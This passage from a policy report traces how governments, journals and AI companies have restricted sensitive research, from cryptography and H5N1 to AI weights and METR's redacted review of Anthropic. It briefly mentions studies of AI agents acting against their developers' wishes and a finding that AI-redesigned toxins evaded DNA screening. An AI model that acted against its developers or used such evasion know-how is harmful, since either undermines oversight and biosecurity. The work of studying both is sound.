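| Method came from a manufacturer in confidence | No license | License needed |
| Weapon data, with government limits on access | License usually needed | License needed and normally refused |

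Federal agencies and federally funded research centers can review their scientists' papers under their own systems without ending the exemption, even though a similar government veto would end it for a university team.

Prepublication review can create a new legal problem for the people who accept it. When researchers volunteer for government review, BIS treats the work as intended for publication once they release it in line with the reviewers' decision, but anything they withhold stays outside the exemption. The dual-use list includes technology for developing products that defeat encryption, so a company that withholds an attack on a cipher at the NSA's request may need a license or a standing exception before it shows the attack to a foreign expert who could help fix the problem. This makes the rules badly suited to managed access, since under the EAR the company could usually publish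 the same mathematics without asking permission.

### The San Diego optics conference

By January 1982, Inman had left the NSA and become deputy director of the CIA. He told a meeting of scientists that other fields, including computing and lasers, should consider the kind of voluntary review that cryptographers had accepted. He warned that the public would demand harsher controls once it learned how much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union.

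That August, a professional society for optical engineers held its annual symposium in San Diego, which was open to foreigners, including scientists from the Soviet bloc. Days before it opened, Pentagon officials warned that some of the papers might contain export-controlled data and said that authors with military funding had not obtained the required clearances. Although none of the papers was classified, authors withdrew more than 100 of the roughly 600.

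The Pentagon may well have been right about some of the papers, since lasers and infrared sensors have obvious military uses. But nobody could review 100 technical papers in a few days, so authors unsure of their position had to choose between withdrawing a harmless talk and risking prosecution. A warning was enough to stop talks, as it had been in 1977, when a letter kept Hellman's students from speaking.

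The Department of Defense later adopted more careful rules. Its instruction on conference papers commits the department not to interfere with how private organizations plan their meetings. If a society cannot or will not restrict attendance at a session, the department can hold its own controlled meeting nearby on the same subject. This protects the open conference, but the most sensitive papers reach a smaller audience.

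### The Corson report

The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel to study the conflict between secrecy and open research. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, led the panel. Unlike the cryptography group of 1980, it received classified briefings on what the Soviet Union was acquiring and how. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared a few weeks after the San Diego conference.

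The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was obtaining a great deal of militarily useful American technology. Most of it came through espionage, legal purchases and illegal sales by companies, and very little came from universities and scientific papers. Within science, the panel worried more about long visits than about papers, because a foreign researcher could learn practical skills by working beside people who had them.

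Broad controls on papers would therefore have blocked only a small leak, and the panel thought they would do serious harm. Scientists find errors in one another's work and build on results from outside their specialty, so restrictions would slow American research as well as Soviet research. The panel preferred to keep the country ahead by letting its scientists work faster, an approach it called "security by accomplishment".

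It recommended strict protection for a few subjects and openness for the rest, a policy often described as "high walls around narrow areas". Most university research would have no restrictions. Research that clearly needed secrecy would be classified. For the small gray area between them, the panel set four conditions, all of which a technology had to meet before the government restricted it:

- The technology is developing quickly, with little time between a scientific result and its use.
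- It has identifiable and direct military applications, or is a dual-use production technique.
- Losing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other countries that have it protect it equally well.

Under government contracts in this gray area, authors would send their manuscripts to the sponsoring agency and the journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. If the agency considered a paper too dangerous to publish, it would have to classify the paper.

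The last of the four conditions deals with independent rediscovery, which most other review systems ignore. An official who wanted to restrict a method would first have to find out who else had it. In AI, this would rule out restrictions on much of what companies now keep secret, since several laboratories often develop similar methods within months of each other. An attack on a widely used cipher could meet all four conditions as long as no foreign laboratory had found it.

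The panel's evidence was also limited to leaks that intelligence agencies had detected, and a foreign government that learns something from a journal leaves less trace than one that buys a machine through a front company. The panel's finding that papers mattered little applied to the Soviet Union, which often had trouble turning a published idea into a working product. China in 2026 has many skilled AI researchers, who can often put a published training method to use quickly.

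### Directive 189

In September 1985, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which went further than the panel by leaving out the gray area. Under the directive, federally funded fundamental research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that believed national security required control over such research at a university or laboratory had to classify it, and could not restrict unclassified results unless a statute allowed it to.

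Having to either classify research or allow its publication forces an official to decide whether disclosure would damage national security and to take responsibility for that decision. Agencies are supposed to decide before awarding a grant. A vaguer category, such as "sensitive", would let officials restrict results without meeting the standard for classification. The system works poorly when an unclassified project unexpectedly produces something dangerous, because an official must then either classify work that may already be on the laptops of a dozen students without clearances or allow it to be published.

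Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* quotes the directive's definition of fundamental research, which excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Much of the work at AI companies falls on the industrial side. The directive also protects only federally funded research, so it does not cover discoveries a company makes with its own money. The company can still use the exemption in the EAR, which does not depend on who funded the research.

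The directive still shapes official practice. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and the Pentagon issued its own guidance supporting it in 2010. The Pentagon's rules on conference papers, as amended in 2018, use the directive's definition of fundamental research. But the directive is a presidential policy, so a president can withdraw it without asking Congress. The exemptions in the export rules would remain in force until the departments changed them. Because the directive makes an exception for statutes, it does not protect a researcher who breaks export law.

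### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

An academic setting gives little protection from export controls, as the case of John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, shows. He was working on an Air Force project to control small drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas, instead of moving flaps on the wings. The contract restricted access by foreigners, but Roth let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, work with project data. In 2006 he took project documents on a lecture trip to China, after the university's export-control officer had warned him about the rules.

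A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of violating the Arms Export Control Act, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth maintained that the work was at too early a stage for the controls to apply. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew the data was on the list of controlled weapons.

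The case matches the last row of the table. Roth's students might have seen similar physics without a license if the Air Force had funded it as open research, but he had accepted restrictions and then ignored them. The government did not have to show that China or Iran had built anything with the data. Professors are rarely prosecuted for sharing technical data, so the law affects universities mostly through caution and paperwork.

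### What the controls cost and what escaped them

*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 study by the National Academies, estimated that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, mainly through lost sales. This is the best-known estimate of their cost, but it covers trade in goods and provides almost no information about their effect on research.

There is less evidence on research. In 2004 two associations of American universities reported that twenty institutions had found 138 cases in about six months in which the sponsor of a research award wanted to approve publications or limit the role of foreign nationals. Many of the sponsors were federal agencies funding unclassified work, nearly two decades after Directive 189 had told agencies to rely on classification. Universities negotiated some of the clauses away and turned down some awards. The study did not measure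 how much science was lost as a result, and it relied on universities that had an interest in showing the problem was serious.

The chilling effect is even harder to measure, since a professor who decides not to invite a foreign student onto a project leaves no record. The effect is probably strongest in fields with many foreign researchers, such as AI.

The controls did not stop determined buyers. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling equipment that Western governments had agreed not to export. The sellers described it as a simpler model on their license applications. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers, although Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter. The Soviets obtained equipment and the skills to run it, as the Corson panel would have expected.

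Controls on goods have worked better in AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, US limits on the sale of advanced chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. Officials can count chips and trace some that disappear, but they have no similar way to check whether an employee has told a friend at another laboratory how a model was trained.

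### The American rule on model weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released a rule that would have controlled AI models themselves. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any public model was then clearly known to have used. A company would have needed a license to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), BIS reasoned that an advanced model sent anywhere outside the United States was more likely to end up in a country such as China, even if the buyer was an American ally.

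The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. A developer could have escaped the rule by posting its weights online, where China could download them too. Commercial interest made that unlikely for the most valuable models, but the rule would still have treated a secure transfer to one foreign partner more strictly than release to everyone.

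The new control would have barely affected unpublished training methods, because it applied to a model's learned weights and not to the instructions for producing them. A company that kept its method secret would still have fallen outside the exemption for fundamental research. But the control list had no general entry for AI training methods, so the company would have needed a license mainly for embargoed countries, blacklisted organizations and certain military uses. It could have explained the method to most foreign colleagues without one. For a rival with enough chips, that explanation might have been more valuable than one finished model, because it would also help with every later model.

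The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Most of the requirements were due to take effect two days later, so there is no evidence about how they would have worked.

In June 2026 the government used export controls against a single company. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a directive that Anthropic disclosed on June 12. The directive told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Brian Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

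The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order restricted access to models, not research, but the two are hard to separate inside an AI company because a foreign safety researcher who is barred from using a model cannot test it for dangerous behavior. A similar order about an unpublished method would divide research teams by citizenship, much as the Air Force contract should have divided Roth's team.

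### China's draft of October 2026

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. Companies would need a license to export a restricted technology and could not export a prohibited one. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

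Chinese officials gave reasons similar to those of American officials. AsiaOne reported that the commerce ministry wanted to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because these provide a model's answers but not its underlying technology.

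The draft controls would exempt technology that is already public through academic papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports that need permission would go through a simpler licensing process. A company would apparently need a license to release a listed technology openly for the first time, but could share it freely afterwards. Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared, before any rules were final. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open model releases by October 22.

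The American exemption is broader because it also covers unpublished research that is intended for publication. Under the EAR, a laboratory that plans to publish a training method can share it with a foreign colleague while the paper is still a draft. Under the Chinese proposal, sharing an unpublished method abroad would require a license if the method were on the restricted list, even if the laboratory planned to publish it, and would be forbidden if the method were on the prohibited list. Methods on neither list would remain uncontrolled.

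The draft is less clear about new scientific papers. If officials treat a first publication as an export, as Dutch officials did with a paper on a bird flu virus in 2012, the controls would amount to prepublication review for the listed methods. If they do not, a researcher could remove a method from control by publishing it, as is possible in the United States. The exemption for existing papers also gives Chinese laboratories a reason to publish sensitive methods before the final list takes effect.

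## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the review of risky biology

In 2012, the Dutch government demanded an export license for one of two papers on H5N1, a strain of bird flu. H5N1 seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. Some virologists had thought H5N1 could never become contagious among mammals.

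Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he told the audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". Counterterrorism officials in Europe and the United States feared that a detailed paper would give someone instructions for starting a pandemic. It might also lead more laboratories to repeat the experiments, and one could accidentally let the virus escape.

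### The board's two decisions

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies, and the authors had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*. In October 2011 the NIH sent the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts that advises the government. The board's advice did not bind the authors or the journals. In 2005 the board had considered two papers on the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about 50 million people, and recommended publishing them.

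This time the board voted unanimously for cuts. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), released that December, the board recommended that the papers report their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government promised to work on a secure way of giving those details to people with a legitimate need for them. The journals would consider printing shortened papers only if such a system existed, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

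In January 2012, leading flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which eventually lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the experts favored printing both papers in full after a delay to explain the work to the public. Most of the 22 were flu researchers, who had more to gain from publication than a security official would.

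The board met again on March 29 and 30 to read revised manuscripts, hear new data and receive a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board's members disagreed about whether either paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought neither did, while the minority thought Fouchier's did and that someone could misuse the paper in the near future. The minority was less worried about Kawaoka's because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

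The US government accepted the new advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven to eight months after the NIH referred them to the board, compared with the 60 days the Corson panel had proposed.

### Why redaction failed

The board changed its mind partly because of new evidence and partly because the government had failed to find a way to carry out the original advice.

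Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, described the problem to NPR in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). In 2011, officials had led members to believe that scientists who needed the details could get them. By March 2012, they were telling the board that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with only some people. The members therefore had to choose between full publication and none.

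Export law was one obstacle. When the two teams reluctantly agreed to hold back details, they lost the exemption for open research and could no longer discuss the work freely with colleagues abroad. Even the foreign experts at the board's March meeting needed special American and Dutch licenses to read the manuscripts, which they received on paper and had to return.

Deciding who should have access would also have been hard. In 1939 Szilard's group could list the few laboratories that needed to see its manuscripts, but the bird flu details might have been useful to researchers and health officials in every country where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. Some of those countries supplied virus samples under a 2011 international agreement, expecting to share in the benefits of the research. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told the board that withholding the methods might endanger that agreement.

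The board's advice also came late. Richard Ebright, a biodefense expert at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers, so restricting them would achieve little. If he was right, redaction would have kept the details mainly from people outside the field. That might still have stopped an amateur, but it would also have excluded health officials who had no contacts in flu research.

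Both sides of the board agreed that the government urgently needed a system of managed access for future papers. In November 2012, the board proposed four tests for deciding when to restrict an H5N1 paper. Reviewers would ask whether the altered virus could do substantial harm to people or animals, whether the harm could come soon, whether vaccines and other defenses were inadequate, and whether someone could misuse the paper without much more information or unusual skill. The board also suggested that a paper might wait until a countermeasure was widely available. Unlike the Corson panel's conditions, the tests do not include whether a foreign laboratory already has the result.

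### The Dutch export license

Dutch officials used export law because they had no other legal means of stopping the paper. They also had to act before Fouchier formally submitted his revised manuscript, because *Science*, an American journal, would then have had a First Amendment right to print it.

In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a license to send the details outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. The EU's list of dual-use items included the virus and the technology for producing it, with exceptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Fouchier thought he qualified for both exceptions. At first he planned to publish without a license, risking up to six years in prison. He applied under protest after a closed meeting of officials and experts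 in The Hague, and received the license on April 27.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement anyway. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes the two rulings that followed. In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem ruled that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research, and that scientists could not decide that question for themselves. The court also rejected the public-domain argument because the paper went beyond known methods, and it treated *Science*'s interest in the paper as a sign that it was new. By that reasoning, hardly any original paper could qualify for the public-domain exception before it was published.

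An appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding whether the law covered the paper. Fouchier already had his license, so the court held that he had nothing to gain from the case. A scientist who wants a court to decide the question apparently has to refuse to apply for a license or be denied one first. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), a presentation in Geneva that August, still described the legal basis for such licenses as unclear.

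The EU rules also gave officials only two choices, to permit full publication or to refuse a license. Enemark suggests a third option, a license to send the complete findings to named recipients at the government's expense. The government would also send the findings to the United Nations office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, so that other countries would have less reason to suspect a secret weapons program. Such a license would have removed the legal obstacle the American board ran into, though scientists would probably get less career benefit from it than from a paper in *Science*.

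### The dispute over benefits and risks

Fouchier argued that health workers who found the same mutations in wild or farmed birds could stamp out an outbreak before it reached people. If that failed, scientists would already have tested vaccines and drugs against a similar virus, which might save months. The board's majority accepted that the data could improve surveillance and help officials decide which vaccines to stockpile.

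The minority doubted that these benefits would arrive soon. They thought H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that too much attention to the laboratory mutations could distract people from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too weak to catch a contagious flu virus before it spread. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, had said much the same and added that the vaccines were not good enough. If they were right, the papers' main public benefit depended on public health improvements that nobody had yet made.

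On the risk of misuse, Fouchier and two colleagues replied that anyone with bad intentions could already find the methods in published work. Enemark answers that a paper brings scattered information together and explains it, so a reader needs less time and skill to use it. The US government made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. But written instructions are less useful than they seem. Enemark cites research on weapons programs by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that how well a group uses acquired knowledge depends heavily on its organization and management, which are hard to copy.

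An accident may have been more likely than an attack. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated a nearly 20 percent chance that a scientist somewhere would be accidentally infected over ten years. Redacting the papers could have lowered that risk only by discouraging other laboratories from repeating the work, because the two original teams already had the virus.

Nobody had the data to settle these arguments. NSABB acknowledged that such decisions "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". No known attack has used either paper, but that is weak evidence about the risk, because such an attack would be rare in any case.

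### Moving review to the funding stage

Fouchier had followed the rules. His laboratory had improved its containment before the work began, and he had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop the code, told Arms Control Law in an interview that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any particular safety rule. The dispute began only when he wanted to publish. By then the virus existed, other scientists knew about it, and the researchers had years of work to lose.

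The American board reached the same conclusion in March 2012, saying that officials should look for such problems early in a project. A new US policy issued that week required agencies to do so for the research they funded. Review at this stage can prevent an accident as well as a dangerous paper. It also raises fewer constitutional problems, because declining to fund an experiment does not forbid anyone to speak.

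But officials have to judge the experiment before they know the result. The NSA had missed the importance of RSA at this stage, and Fouchier's own team was surprised that its experiment worked. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences therefore recommended a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its existing offices had enough expertise.

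That month the White House paused new grants for gain-of-function research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new properties. The pause followed a summer in which federal laboratories had accidentally shipped live anthrax and found forgotten samples of smallpox. The government lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest proposals individually.

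In May 2024, the Biden administration combined several sets of rules into one policy. Researchers would assess their own proposals, their universities would check the assessments, and the funding agency would make the decision. Work that might produce a pandemic pathogen would get an additional review at a higher level. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

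The replacement came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. Fouchier and Kawaoka presumably could not get federal money for their studies today. The ban also covers reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 virus, the subject of the papers the board cleared in 2005.

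The new policy appears to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules focused on listed pathogens or viruses that might cause a pandemic. Researchers and universities must identify potentially dangerous projects and assess their risks and benefits before applying for a grant. An independent board will then review proposals that might fall under the ban, a job funding agencies used to do themselves. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

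Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials applied it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage infectious-disease research in general. The existing suspensions give her worry some support. Forty projects that officials halted in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance.

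Withholding grants doesn't restrain a company that pays for its own experiments, so such companies will remain outside most of this system until Congress passes a law covering privately funded biology. The White House plans to ask for one.

### The DNA screening paper of 2025

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper under the kind of arrangement it had asked for in 2011. The paper was about the software that companies use to check orders for custom-made DNA against known toxins and pathogens and flag suspicious matches. Two years earlier, while preparing a case study for a workshop, the Microsoft researchers Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz had discovered that open-source AI tools could redesign toxic proteins in ways that might get past the screening, as Microsoft recounts in a conversation with three of the paper's authors.

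The researchers sent redesigned sequences to four developers of screening software. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the programs failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers updated their products, each program missed only a few percent. The team used another AI tool to predict which redesigned proteins would fold into a working shape, so it is uncertain how many would have been toxic. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that updated software can flag such proteins even after AI has altered their sequences.

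The two years between discovery and publication gave the developers time to fix their software. The biosecurity board had raised a similar idea in 2012, that a paper could be held until defenses were ready. Readers of *Science* could then learn about both the weakness and the fix. The more sensitive material, including the redesigned sequences, went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

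Researchers who want the restricted material apply to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits further sharing. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how dangerous they are, so an applicant may receive only some of the material. The arrangement also allows material to be released once the danger has passed, and another organization to take over if IBBIS closes. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, though IBBIS's technical lead was one of the paper's authors.

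There seems to be no public record of how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long it takes to answer, so it is too early to say whether IBBIS handles requests more quickly or fairly than a government office would.

The arrangement was easier to set up than one for the bird flu papers would have been. Relatively few people need the redesigned sequences, mainly those who build or test screening software, and the four developers in the study had already worked with them. A DNA company can protect itself by installing an update without seeing the dangerous examples, but health officials trying to detect a mutated flu virus would have needed to know which mutations to look for.

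Restricting the data does not prevent independent rediscovery, because a skilled person could use the freely available design tools to produce new sequences without applying to IBBIS. The main protection is the updated software, which works only if DNA companies use it. The latest US screening policy covers federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and Congress would have to pass a law to extend it to other buyers.

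## How AI companies review their own research papers

Microsoft's researchers held back their DNA screening paper until developers had updated the software, though no official had ordered them to. AI companies decide which findings to publish and when, so much of the research a government reviewer might want to see already goes through private review. In some ways an employer has more power over a paper than an agency does. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and AI researchers usually sign contracts that keep their work confidential unless the company releases it. The company can generally refuse permission to publish without meeting a deadline, giving reasons or offering an appeal.

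### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI warned that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but at first released only a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

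When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is only weak evidence that misuse was rare, because it is hard to tell which program wrote an anonymous post, but no large volume of fake news from GPT-2 ever became apparent. Propagandists did use later, better models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its products, and said that none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them.

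The staged release limited access to the technology only briefly. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published enough about its method for capable outsiders to train their own model. Still, the company had stated its fears, and it lifted the restriction within nine months.

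OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its March 2023 technical report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report didn't rank the two reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important one at the time.

### Google DeepMind's six-month hold

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. They had spoken to seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer today. Google scientists published that design in 2017, and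 nearly all chatbots, including those of Google's competitors, now depend on it.

A current employee told the newspaper that it had become especially hard to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. Another source said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, saying it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The same person said the new rules spared researchers from working on papers DeepMind would never approve, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

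A hold based on strategic value is a poor safety measure. It would delay a harmless method for training models more cheaply but might not delay a dangerous finding with no commercial use. The hold is also much longer than the Pentagon's target for technical papers. It is about twice the lead over Chinese models that one of Reuters' sources described in December 2026, so competitors might well have found a similar method before a paper appeared.

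In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. That month Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said the company had fired her. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute over its review gave it far more publicity than it would otherwise have had.

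### OpenAI's economists

No plausible safety concern explains the dispute over OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025, Maxwell Zeff reported in *WIRED* that, according to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

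Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesman said the company had hired its first chief economist and broadened its research, and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits.

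If OpenAI did hold back forecasts of unemployment, the likely reasons were reputation and politics, since readers cannot use such a forecast to attack anyone. But no suppressed paper is public, and a company may have good reasons to reject a weak forecast. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, cited the company's publishing limits as one reason he left in 2024. He also said that some limits were reasonable and that he had helped write several versions of the company's policy.

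These disputes became public because employees talked to reporters or quit. A paper that a company quietly turns down leaves no public record, so delay and overclassification are even harder to measure at AI companies than at the Pentagon.

### How companies review what outsiders write about them

Companies also review the work of outside evaluators of their systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access to the information and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, access similar to an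 employee's.

The terms of such work have varied widely, even for one evaluator. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for a study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The companies let METR publish without their final approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to the conclusions.

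Anthropic had much more power over a review of its August 2026 report on the risks posed by its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, and they expected different terms in future.

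### What readers can check in METR's November assessment

On November 5, 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the most important test of the new arrangement so far. If AI systems can improve their successors, progress could become too fast for either the company or a government to respond to new dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

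METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. It also published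 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can check some of the argument, including which choices in the analysis would change the headline figure. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this last difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less narrowly tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

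The result also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot run to confirm the scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from Anthropic's released models alone, one could reasonably argue for a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores make that much harder to believe.

Readers are even less able to check claims about what will happen next. METR saw figures on several stages of training, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for a future model. It reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A government deciding whether it had two years or six months to prepare would particularly want to read that analysis. Outside experts might also interpret it differently, since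 METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible explanations.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report revealed uncertainty that the public version left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

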